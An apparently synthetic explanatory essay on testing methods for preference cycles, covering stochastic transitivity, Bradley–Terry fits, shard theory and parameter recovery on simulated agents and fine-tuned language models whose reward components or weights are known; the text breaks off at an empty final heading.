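# Testing preference-cycle methods on agents whose reward components are known

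## Preference cycles and why a test for them needs agents with known goals

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise choices that runs in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Psychologists and economists have long studied these cycles in people, usually as departures from rational choice. Language models produce them too. Some AI researchers think an agent that chooses in cycles may be judging by several internal criteria that can conflict, and they hope to use the cycles to work out how many criteria it has and what they are. Nobody knows the right answer for a commercial language model, so researchers cannot check whether a test has found it. They can instead run the test on an agent they have built with known rewards, known weights or a known decision rule, and mark the test's answer right or wrong.

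### Choices that run in a circle

An agent shows a pairwise preference when it has to choose between two options. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

A chatbot might have to choose between three draft replies to a customer, comparing two at a time. Each draft earns points for three qualities.

| Draft | Accuracy | Brevity | Courtesy | Total |
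|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Suppose a chatbot compares three drafts on accuracy, brevity and courtesy. From best to worst, the drafts rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on courtesy. Each time the chatbot compares a pair, it picks one of the three qualities at random and chooses the draft that ranks higher on it. It chooses A over B two times in three, because A ranks higher on accuracy and courtesy. It also chooses B over C two times in three (accuracy and brevity), and C over A two times in three (brevity and courtesy). Its majority choices form a cycle, although each of the three rankings is transitive. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the same numbers for a population split evenly among three such rankings, which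 is Condorcet's voting paradox.

Because the chatbot's choices vary from trial to trial, ordinary transitivity doesn't apply to them directly, so theorists use probabilistic versions. P(A, B) is the chance that the agent chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A, C) is at least 1/2. The chatbot violates this condition because its P(A, C) is only 1/3. Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same conditions, that P(A, C) be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities.

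The difference between these conditions matters in practice. If the chatbot still uses the same three criteria but chooses by accuracy 60 per cent of the time and by brevity and courtesy 20 per cent each, it picks A over B with probability 0.8, B over C with probability 0.8, and A over C with probability 0.6. The weak condition holds and there is no longer a cycle, but the strong condition fails because 0.6 is less than 0.8.

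People seem to behave more like this second chatbot. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a paper on choices between lotteries, cites a review that found much evidence against the strong condition in human choice but little against the weak one. The paper's own theory also allows systematic failures of the strong condition but treats any failure of the weak one as chance variation. A failure of the strong condition is therefore easier to find than a cycle, but it is also harder to interpret.

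### Why one score cannot produce a stable cycle

The standard model of pairwise choice gives each option a single score. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores u:

P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an agent that gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0 would take A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 73 per cent, and A over C 88 per cent. Developers of language models use the same formula to fit reward models, which are networks that learn to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that using so few parameters limits what the Bradley–Terry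 model can represent. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only 49 free parameters to fit them. It always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

Even without the logistic formula, one fixed score per draft cannot explain the cycle if the chatbot takes the higher-scoring draft more often than not. A's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that, where there are no exact ties, some assignment of scores matches every majority choice if and only if there is no cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a tester who has data on every pair need only check triples. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language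 Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, similarly state that weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when one utility score per option can account for which option the agent picks at least half the time.

A more sensitive check is available if we assume the Bradley–Terry formula. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the logarithms of the odds for each choice, added up around a circle, total zero for every circle if and only if Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly. For the scores of 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For the chatbot with equal odds, it is three times the logarithm of 2, or about 2.08. For the chatbot that favours accuracy, it is about 2.37, so that chatbot fails this check even though it shows no cycle. But the same paper shows that uneven attention, under which an agent weighs some comparisons more carefully than others, generally makes the sum nonzero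 too, so an agent with one reward can also fail the check.

All these results concern an agent's underlying choice probabilities. A short run of choices can contain a cycle by chance, and one noisy score is enough to produce it.

A stable cycle rules out a single fixed score, but it does not quite establish that the agent has several criteria. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, a paper on whether "better than" must be transitive, separates two ways in which a cycle can arise. The value of an option may have several dimensions, which the agent combines by some rule other than addition. Or the value may have only one dimension but change with the alternative on offer. A chatbot that scored A highly beside B and poorly beside C would cycle without having three standards. Muñoz also notes that adding the dimensions together gives each option a single number, which restores transitivity.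 In the table of drafts the totals are 12, 10 and 7, so a chatbot that chose by total would never cycle.

### The claim of competing values

Cycles are particularly relevant to shard theory, a research programme about how the rewards used in training relate to the values an agent ends up with. The Alignment Forum's introduction, *Shard Theory*, describes shards as computations in a neural network that steer behaviour and become active in certain contexts. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, which makes the shard more likely to activate again in similar contexts. On this view, a trained agent holds many such values, and the situation determines which prevails. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI risk research, contrasted two possibilities in an interview with Quintin Pope, a leading researcher in the field: superhuman AI might ruthlessly pursue one coherent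 utility function, or it might be closer to a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

The pair of options on offer is part of the situation, so different pairs can activate different shards. If a choice between A and B activates a shard for accuracy, and a choice between C and A activates one for courtesy, the agent's choices could well form a cycle. Whether an agent cycles is only weak evidence about shard theory, however. The theory's proponents also expect capable shards to bargain with one another, and shards that bargained perfectly would act much like a single utility function, so the theory could hold even for an agent without cycles. An agent that applied three fixed standards in every context by majority vote would cycle as well. Evidence for shard theory would have to show which values are present and when each of them takes over.

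### Four things to recover

A test might try to establish whether an agent has more than one criterion, how many it has (count recovery), what each criterion favours (identity recovery), and which combination rule the agent uses to turn them into one choice. A test that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. The table below keeps the chatbot's three criteria and changes only the combination rule.

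| Combination rule | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one criterion at random, equal odds | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Pick one at random, accuracy 60% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| Majority vote of the three | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Add up the points | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

A test that looked only for cycles would detect several criteria under two of these rules. Under the other two, it would report one criterion for an agent that has several, which is a miss. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the test reports several criteria for an agent that has one.

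When options are few, a test for cycles may usually miss that an agent has several criteria. Liu and colleagues simulated populations divided at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and only about 6 per cent of the divisions gave a cycle. The same arithmetic applies to one agent that picks among six internal rankings with random odds. But if at least three people each draw a ranking at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere in the majority preferences approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Criteria inside a trained agent are unlikely to be independent (accuracy and brevity may go together), so the chance of a cycle in a real system probably lies somewhere in between. A tester who finds no cycle among a handful of options therefore has little reason to report that an agent has only one criterion.

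The choices provide some information about the combination rule. Song and colleagues give an inequality that any agent must satisfy if it picks at random from a set of transitive rankings: P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1. The left side is exactly 1 for both versions of the chatbot that pick a criterion at random. It is 2 for majority vote, so random picking cannot explain those choices. But it is also 1 for adding up the points, so an agent that satisfies the inequality could be picking at random or adding up points.

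It is harder to identify which rankings an agent uses. An agent that ranks the drafts A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half takes each draft over each other draft exactly half the time. So does an agent that switches in the same way between B, C, A and its reverse, and so does one that tosses a coin and has no criteria. If the tester records only how often each option wins, no number of pairwise choices will distinguish these agents. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports as a general result that pairwise choices alone do not identify the underlying types in a group of people with different tastes, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Fang and colleagues likewise call mixtures of several Bradley–Terry models notoriously difficult to analyse. Some studies avoid the issue by claiming less. *Multiple latent orderings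 better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) interprets cycles in language models as the product of several rankings, but claims only that the models behave *as if* they had them.

### Checking a method against a known answer

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before AI researchers did. They fit mathematical models to people's choices to estimate quantities they can't observe directly, such as how fast someone learns. The standard way to check this method is parameter recovery, which Wilson and Collins (2019) describe in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. Researchers simulate an agent with known settings, run the usual analysis on its choices, and compare the estimated settings with the true ones.

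Wilson and Collins give the example of an agent choosing between two slot machines, one that pays out 20 per cent of the time and one that pays out 80 per cent. The agent has a learning rate (how far each result shifts its estimate of a machine) and an inverse temperature (how consistently it picks the machine it rates higher). Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 such agents with different settings, for 1,000 choices each. The analysis recovered both settings fairly well overall, but it did best when the inverse temperature was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both the inverse temperature and the learning rate got worse. So a method can work for some agents and fail for others of the same design, and a tester has to vary the settings to find out where it fails.

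A similar check applies to choosing between whole models. The researcher simulates choices from each candidate, fits every candidate to every set of choices, and tabulates how often each one wins on the data each one generated. *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, a psychology study, ran this check and the one for a model's settings, using 200 simulated datasets. The true and recovered values of its best model's two settings had correlations of 0.948 and 0.996, and the check correctly identified each candidate model from its own data. For a method that counts an agent's criteria, the table's rows would be the true counts and its columns the reported counts. False alarms would appear in the row for agents with one criterion, and misses in the column for a reported count of one.

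Testers most want to know how likely a positive result is to be correct, and they cannot work this out from even a good table alone. Wilson and Collins warn that the probability of a result given the true model differs from the probability of the model given the result. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of agents with several criteria and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the rest. If only one agent in ten has several criteria, fewer than half of the positive results will be correct. Nobody knows what proportion of frontier models have several criteria.

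Agreement between methods on real models is some evidence that they work, but it can't replace tests on built agents, because two methods that start from the same choices can share the same mistake. If both treat uneven attention as a second criterion, both will report two criteria in an agent that has one, however much data they get. A good fit doesn't rule out mistakes either. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, written for researchers who combine brain recordings with choices, cautions that a procedure can give realistic-looking results and still fail to recover the settings that produced simulated data. Researchers can detect such errors only by testing the method on an agent whose criteria are known. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* notes that an experimenter can set a virtual agent's learning rate to 0.2 and know it, which is never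 possible with a human participant.

Wilson and Collins call successful recovery the best case, because the simulated agent follows exactly the model that the analysis assumes, and minds are likely to be more complicated. Failure is therefore more informative than success. If a method cannot count the criteria in an agent built to its own assumptions, there is no reason to trust its count in a frontier model.

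### Three rewards need not make three criteria

The programmer of a simulated chooser wrote the rule that makes its choices, so the correct answer for a test is fully known. The developers of a trained network know its reward components, which are the separate reward signals they trained it on, but they don't know whether each one became an internal criterion.

Suppose developers train the chatbot on separate rewards for accuracy, brevity and courtesy, and add the three into one number before each update. This procedure doesn't force the network to keep the three standards separate, and it may instead learn to estimate the total. If the short drafts in its training data were nearly always the polite ones, a single preference for short drafts would earn both the brevity and courtesy rewards. If courtesy hardly varied, the network might never learn to track it. The network could also learn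 more than three standards. According to shard theory, one reward may strengthen several computations, each responding to a different sign that reward is near.

A test that reports two criteria in this chatbot may be right or may have missed one. To find out which, researchers need evidence beyond the chatbot's choices. One source is ablation, which means switching off part of the network to see how its behaviour changes. If switching off one part stops the chatbot favouring courteous answers but it still favours brief ones, that is some reason to count courtesy and brevity separately. Without such evidence, a mismatch between the test's count and the number of rewards could be due to either the test or the training.

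## A single reward whose noisy estimates produce cycles

Agents that have a single reward but still make cyclic choices are the most likely to produce false positives. They are easy to build, because either noise in the agent's reward estimates or a short memory of the rewards it has earned is enough to cause cycles.

### Three options worth the same

Suppose an agent cares about one reward and estimates how much of it each option will bring. Its estimate for option A is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9; for B, 1, 6 or 8; and for C, 3, 5 or 7. Whenever it compares two options, it makes a fresh estimate of each and chooses the one with the higher estimate. The estimates average 5 for every option, so the agent has no real reason to favour any of them. Each comparison has nine equally likely pairs of estimates.

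| Comparison | Pairs of estimates that give this result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 2 over 1; 4 over 1; 9 over 1, 6 and 8 | 5/9 |
| B beats C | 6 over 3 and 5; 8 over 3, 5 and 7 | 5/9 |
| C beats A | 3 over 2; 5 over 2 and 4; 7 over 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

The agent's majority choices form a cycle, and more data will only confirm it. A tester needs ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.497) / 0.0556)² ≈ 500 comparisons of each pair to tell a rate of 5/9 from an even split, using a one-sided 5 per cent test with an 80 per cent chance of success. Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for 5 and 80 per cent, 0.5 and 0.497 are the standard deviations of one choice under the two rates, and 0.0556 is the margin. With that many comparisons, all three pairs would pass only about half the time, since 0.8³ is 0.51. An 80 per cent chance of confirming the whole cycle requires about 780 comparisons per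 pair.

A tester could also mistake this agent for one with several rankings. If the agent estimated all three options at once, eight of the 27 possible sets of estimates would give the ranking B, C, A. Five each would give A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Two each would give B, A, C and C, B, A. An agent that held these six fixed rankings and picked among them with those odds would make every choice at the same rate, whether offered two options or all three, so a tester could not distinguish the two agents by how often each option wins.

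The cycle depends on the noise having different distributions for different options. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that an agent with one distinct score per option can't violate weak stochastic transitivity if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The difference between two such noise terms is symmetric around zero, so the option with the higher score wins more than half the time. This guarantee no longer holds if the distributions differ. Their example is a set of four dice due to Efron, in which each die beats the next with probability 2/3 and the last beats the first with the same probability. One die has sides 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 and the highest average of the four, 3.33, yet it loses with probability 2/3 to a die that always shows 3.

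Steinhaus and Trybula proved that when independent noise produces a cycle among three options, the weakest link can't exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or 61.8 per cent. The chatbot that chose among accuracy, brevity and courtesy at equal odds had links of 66.7 per cent, so independent noise around one score per draft could not have produced its cycle. A tester can rule out that explanation when all three links exceed 61.8 per cent, but not when the weakest link is below that limit.

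### A learner that remembers one payoff

A reinforcement learner with a single reward can also have cyclic preferences, because its estimates of that reward are noisy. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa, 2019) studies a learner whose only reward is a payoff and whose memory can be as short as one trial. Each option has a fixed baseline strength equal to its average payoff, and the option chosen last also gets credit for its latest payoff. The learner then chooses by the logistic formula, with these strengths in place of Bradley–Terry scores. Over many trials, its choices between two options settle into stable proportions, and Perepelitsa defines the preferred option as the one it chooses more than half the time.

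Perepelitsa proves that these preferences can be intransitive. The proof starts with two gambles, X and Y, that have the same average payoff and that the learner chooses equally often. A small change in a rival gamble's average payoff affects X and Y differently. Perepelitsa then finds a gamble Z, with a slightly higher average, that ties with X but loses to Y. Small changes to the payoffs break the ties, so that the learner prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

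The effect need not be small. Applying the same rule to three gambles makes it plain:

- A sure thing always pays 2.
- A coin flip pays 42 or loses 42, for an average of 0.
- A long shot pays 42 one time in three and otherwise loses 12, for an average of 6.

What matters is how often the learner leaves each gamble after playing it.

| Pair | Leaves the first | Leaves the second | Long-run share of the first |
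|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing, coin flip | 2% | 50% | 97% |
| Coin flip, long shot | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| Long shot, sure thing | 67% | 88% | 57% |

The learner abandons either gamble after a loss. The coin flip loses half the time and the long shot two times in three, so the learner plays the coin flip more than the long shot. It almost never leaves the sure thing for the coin flip, whose baseline is 0, but it usually leaves it for the long shot, whose baseline is 6. The sure thing's value is the same in both cases, but how often the learner chooses it depends on what else is available. Muñoz described this route to a cycle for values with a single dimension.

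The baseline and the latest payoff are two estimates of the same payoff, one long-run and one recent, rather than two criteria. They converge as memory lengthens. Perepelitsa shows that with a very long memory the choice probabilities obey Luce's choice axiom, which for pairs amounts to a Bradley–Terry model, and the cycle disappears. Wiping the memory before every comparison also removes the cycle, because only the baselines are left. Testers can use this as a simple control, because a cycle that vanishes when each comparison starts afresh was produced by the agent's history.

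### Lotteries designed to make people cycle

Steinhaus and Trybula described the paradox behind the three-option example in 1959, and psychologists have since tested it on people. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed 11 sets of three lotteries and gave them to 100 students at the University of Warwick. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. The students chose between every pair twice, with other tasks in between, and one of their answers, drawn at random, was played for money.

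The set that produced the most cycles had one lottery paying £15, £15 or £3, one paying £10 for certain, and one paying £27, £5 or £5. About 59 per cent of the students' triples of choices from this set were cycles. The rate was 18 per cent or higher in the other designed sets and 6 per cent in a more conventional control set. Butler and Pogrebna compare these rates with the most that noise could produce. Random errors around a transitive preference give cycles at most 25 per cent of the time, and a fresh random draw from several transitive rankings for each choice gives at most 8/27, or 29.6 per cent, so the best set's rate is well above both limits.

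The repeated answers are also evidence against simple error as the cause of the cycles. In 366 of 1,000 cases, a student gave the same three answers to a set both times, and 117 of those repeated patterns were cycles. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated answers to separate errors from preferences and found more modest support for cycles, with significant evidence in four of the 11 sets.

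Most cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the noisy-estimate account predicts, by about 19 percentage points to 7. A person who imagined one prize from each lottery and took the larger would act like the agent with three estimates, and would choose the lottery of £15, £15 or £3 over the certain £10. So this mechanism inspired the lotteries but doesn't explain most of the cycles they produced. Nobody knows how many criteria the students used. They may have cared only about money and compared lotteries in a way that depended on the pair, or they may have weighed the size of a prize against its chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether a test that reported several criteria would be right.

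### Asking whether transitive rankings could explain the choices

Much of the case for preference cycles in people goes back to a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky, which he took as evidence that some people ignore small differences on one attribute. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data and those from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They mainly object that researchers treated a violation of weak stochastic transitivity as proof of intransitive preference.

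They illustrate the mistake with an academic whose student chooses which two meeting places to offer her. She always takes the one nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three buildings on three days of the week. Over a term, her choices form the same cycle as the chatbot's, at the same rates, but distance is her only criterion. Her location changes her distance to all three places at once, so the noise in her preferences is correlated across options, which is how her choices can exceed the 61.8 per cent limit.

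Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a more permissive null hypothesis, in which the chooser may have a different transitive ranking on every trial. With up to five options and no ties, choices fit this hypothesis exactly when every triple satisfies the inequality from Song and colleagues, P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1. Five options give 20 such inequalities, which Regenwetter and colleagues test jointly because testing them one at a time would inflate the rate of false positives.

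Tversky had picked eight participants out of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles. Six of the eight broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by more than chance would allow. Of 107 data sets pooled over participants, 12 fell outside the permitted region, four of them significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 unselected students, three sets of gambles and 20 choices per pair. Two of the 54 resulting data sets failed the test, both from the same student. In simulations the test rejected 76.6 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives, so low power alone doesn't explain why the other data sets passed.

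Regenwetter and colleagues also show that a raw count of cycles provides little information. The two data sets that failed contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, but twelve data sets with more than 29 passed.

This test is better suited to their question than to counting criteria. The three-estimate agent passes, with a left-hand side of 2/3, as does the chatbot that picks a criterion at random. The short-memory learner has only one reward but fails, at 0.97 + 0.57 − 0.43 = 1.11. A failure rules out any fixed mixture of transitive rankings, including any one-score agent whose noise, correlated or not, doesn't depend on the pair offered. A pass is less informative because, as Butler and Pogrebna note, intransitive preferences can also satisfy the inequality. For instance, an agent that follows a cycle half the time and its reverse the other half chooses each option in a pair half the time.

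### Looking for a cyclic component

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, start from comparisons that yield a margin, such as the points by which one team beats another. They split the expected margins into a linear part, which differences between scores can explain, and a cyclic part, which they can't. The test fits the best scores u and adds up what is left over:

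R = sum over pairs of n × (average margin − (u_i − u_j))²

Here n is the number of comparisons of the pair. A large R means scores alone don't fit the comparisons. The comparisons must include at least one closed triangle, because without a closed loop some set of scores will always fit perfectly.

This uses much more of the data than counting cycles does. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and a small cyclic part, the test detected the cyclic part 82 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the classic Kendall–Smith test, which counts cyclic triples. The new test also rejected the scores-only model in all nine seasons of American professional basketball to which it was applied.

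Margins can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 1 on average, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 1. If these margins were differences between scores, A would beat C by 2, so the margins have a cyclic part of 1/3 per pair. The options still rank A, B, C. Singh and Davidov say that intransitivity appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the linear one.

A test on margins would find no cyclic part in the three-estimate agent, because its average margin is zero for every pair. But a tester usually sees only which option the agent picked. Singh and Davidov offer a version for that case based on the Bradley–Terry model, though they call this version not fully satisfactory for yes-or-no data. Its null hypothesis is narrower, so with enough choices the test would reject it for the three-estimate agent, and also for some agents with one score per option and no cycles.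 For example, if an agent has scores of 2, 1 and 0 and chooses with normally distributed rather than logistic noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for each difference, the log odds around the circle add up to −0.42 instead of zero.

### The strong-transitivity deficit

Chawla and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on the shape of the noise. Any agent that adds independent, identically distributed noise to one score per option satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, whatever that distribution is. So they measure how far choices fall short of it:

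D = average over triples of max( max(P(i, j), P(j, k)) − P(i, k), 0 )

For the chatbot that chooses by accuracy 60 per cent of the time, the deficit is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Even a perfectly transitive agent will show some deficit in a finite sample, so the test has to work out how much to expect:

1. Compute each option's Borda count, which is its average win rate against all the others, and put each triple i, j, k in descending order of these counts.
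2. Compute D from the observed win rates.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the win rate of a pair from the gap between its Borda counts. The curve can have any shape so long as it never falls and gives 1/2 at a gap of zero.
4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve, with as many comparisons per pair as the real data, and compute D for each.
5. Report the share of simulated deficits at least as large as the observed one.

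Chawla and colleagues also repeat the test separately for each prompt wording and order of presentation, so that a change of wording can't have the same effect as the academic's timetable. Nearly all the language models they tried failed the test. This rules out a single score with equal, independent noise, but not one whose estimates are noisier for some options than for others, which an agent might well have if it knows some options better. Chawla and colleagues also list correlated noise as an explanation they can't distinguish from several orderings.

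Working through the agents with known answers shows how the tests differ. The table gives the verdict on three options with unlimited data.

| Agent | Criteria | Majority cycle? | Fails transitive-mixture test? | Fails Bradley–Terry fit? | Fails deficit test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, logistic noise | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| One score, normal noise | 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Three noisy estimates | 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Half the time |
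| Short-memory learner | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random criterion, equal odds | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Half the time |
| Random criterion, accuracy 60% | 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority vote | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds up the points | 3 | No | No | No | No |

Every test gives the same result for the agent with three noisy estimates as for the chatbot with three criteria. The odd entries in the last column come from the sorting step. When a cycle is evenly balanced, the Borda counts are nearly tied, so their order is random, and half the possible orders show no deficit. The learner's lopsided cycle always produces an order that shows no deficit. With 50 options, as in the study by Chawla and colleagues, comparisons with the other 47 mostly determine the order, so this effect matters less.

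Even with many options, the curve in step 3 can fit poorly when scores are widely spread, because it uses the Borda gap in place of the score gap, and the derivation justifies this only when scores lie close together. For example, suppose there are 50 options with Bradley–Terry scores of 10, 7 and 0.1, and 47 scores of 0. The top option beats the runner-up 95 per cent of the time, but their Borda counts differ by only 0.019 because both almost always beat the other options. The option at 0.1 beats one at 0 just 52.5 per cent of the time, yet their Borda counts differ by 0.024. No curve that rises with the gap can fit both pairs, so the simulated data will not resemble the agent's real choices. A tester can't tell from the derivation whether this makes false alarms more or less common, but can find out by simulating one-score agents with widely spread scores and checking whether the test rejects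 no more than 5 per cent of them at the 5 per cent level.

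## Language models trained to weigh five attributes: several criteria and no cycle

An agent can judge by several criteria without ever choosing in a cycle, as the chatbot that added up its points did, so a test that looks only for cycles will miss that the agent has several criteria. The most common way of combining rewards produces such agents, and researchers have built some by fine-tuning language models to choose according to known weights on five attributes. A regression recovers those weights from the models' choices fairly well, but it starts from a list of attributes the researchers supplied.

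### Why separately scored options cannot cycle

Suppose an agent has k rewards, and option A earns the amounts r_1(A), …, r_k(A). The agent combines them into one score by some formula f and takes the option with the higher score:

s(A) = f(r_1(A), …, r_k(A))

s(A) is a single fixed score no matter how many rewards go into it, so the proof that one score can't produce a cycle still applies: if s(A) > s(B) and s(B) > s(C), then s(A) > s(C). This holds for any scoring formula, as long as A's score doesn't depend on which option it is compared with.

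For example, a delivery robot might choose among three routes, with a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety. The last two columns show what would happen if it multiplied the two ratings or used only the lower one.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 30 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 36 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 28 | 4 |

Speed and safety rank the routes in opposite orders. The weighted sum ranks them A, B, C; the product ranks them B, A, C; and the minimum ranks them B, C, A. The rules don't all put the same route first, but none of them produces a cycle. Noise that differs from route to route could still make the robot cycle, but it can do the same to an agent with one reward, so the cycle wouldn't show how many criteria the robot has.

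The weighted sum also ranks these routes as speed alone does, so a robot that ignored safety would make the same three choices. A tester could tell the two robots apart by adding a route D with 9 for speed and 9 for safety. The robot that ignores safety would still take A, while the other would take D, which scores 9.0. A test that records only which option won leaves out the useful evidence, which is how choices change with the attributes. Even with that evidence, a tester can't distinguish a robot with two standards from a robot with one standard whose formula includes both speed and safety, because any difference between them lies inside the network.

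### One number for each policy

Reinforcement learning with several rewards usually relies on a rule of this kind. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe the standard set-up in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Each action earns a list of rewards, one for each objective, and the value of a policy (a way of choosing actions in each situation) is the list of its expected total rewards. Two policies may have no natural order, because one may be faster and the other safer. A utility function (or scalarisation function) turns each list into one number, so that all the policies can be ranked.

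If the function is a weighted sum, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, as *AETDICE* (2026) explains, because it makes no difference whether the agent averages over outcomes before or after applying the function. With other functions, the order does matter. Suppose utility is the lower of the speed and safety totals. One policy earns 10 for speed and 0 for safety half the time, and the reverse the other half, while a second policy always earns 4 for each. An agent that averages first scores the first policy 5 and the second 4, so it prefers the first. An agent that applies the function to each outcome and then averages scores them 0 and 4, so it prefers the second. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes another version, in which the agent applies the function at every time step and adds up the results. All these methods give each policy one number,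 so none can produce a preference cycle.

Developers train language models in much the same way. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call scalarisation the common practice and compare nine versions of it. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, to be accurate, concise and clear. With eight of the versions, its answers became shorter and clearer but less accurate, and with the ninth it failed to learn. On another small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most versions improved all three qualities. The list of rewards used in training therefore doesn't reliably show what a model has learned to pursue.

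Any agent that always picks options by a combined score of this kind will have no preference cycles, so a cycle test will not detect that it weighs several criteria. A network trained on a combined reward may still cycle, because it may learn the rule imperfectly.

Agents that score whole policies instead of single options are also an exception. Hayes and colleagues note that a policy that chooses at random can be strictly better than any that doesn't. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same two of three routes and wants to maximize the lower of its average speed and average safety. Route X scores 3 for speed and 1 for safety, Y scores 1 and 4, and Z scores 6 and 2.

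- Between X and Y, the agent takes X 60 per cent of the time, which gives it an average of 2.2 on both.
- Between Y and Z, it takes Y 57 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.1 on both.
- Between Z and X, it always takes Z, which is better on both.

This agent's majority choices form a cycle, although it ranks policies by a single number. Route Y is valuable to the agent because it offsets the other route, so how often the agent takes Y depends on what the other route is.

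Any stable cycle needs some dependence of this sort. Tversky's paper on his 1969 experiment, *Intransitivity of Preferences*, analyses a general rule that compares options one attribute at a time. The agent prefers A to B if

φ_1(a_1 − b_1) + … + φ_k(a_k − b_k) > 0

where a_i and b_i are the two options' values on attribute i, and φ_i says how much a difference of that size counts. If each φ_i simply multiplies the difference by a weight, the sum equals s(A) − s(B) and the proof applies. If φ_i ignores small differences, or counts only which option is ahead, as a majority vote does, the sum no longer splits into two separate scores and cycles become possible.

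### A hundred sets of weights in one model

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models released in 2024, to follow the weighted-sum rule. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of decision. For instance, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The character then chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

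They fine-tuned both models on the same 5,000 choices, 50 for each character. The training examples contained the options and the choices but never the weights. To see what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had each one make 50 new decisions for every character, each in a fresh conversation. They then estimated the weights by logistic regression, which models the log-odds of choosing A as a weighted sum of the five differences between A and B:

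d_i = (a_i − b_i) / (max_i − min_i)

Dividing by each attribute's range puts square feet and decibels on the same scale. The estimated weights correlated with the targets at r = .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

A model that learned this rule perfectly would never choose in a cycle, however many options a tester gave it. A cycle test therefore cannot show that the model weighs several attributes, but the regression can, because it uses the attribute values. In effect, it fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each option's score is a weighted sum of its attributes.

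The correlations may fall short of 1 because the models did not learn the weights exactly, because 50 choices are too few to estimate five weights exactly, or both. A parameter-recovery check would distinguish these explanations by running the same regression on 50 choices from a simulated chooser that follows the target weights perfectly. If that also gave a correlation of about .85, the shortfall would come from the regression, and the models would have learned their weights almost perfectly.

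### What the researchers supplied

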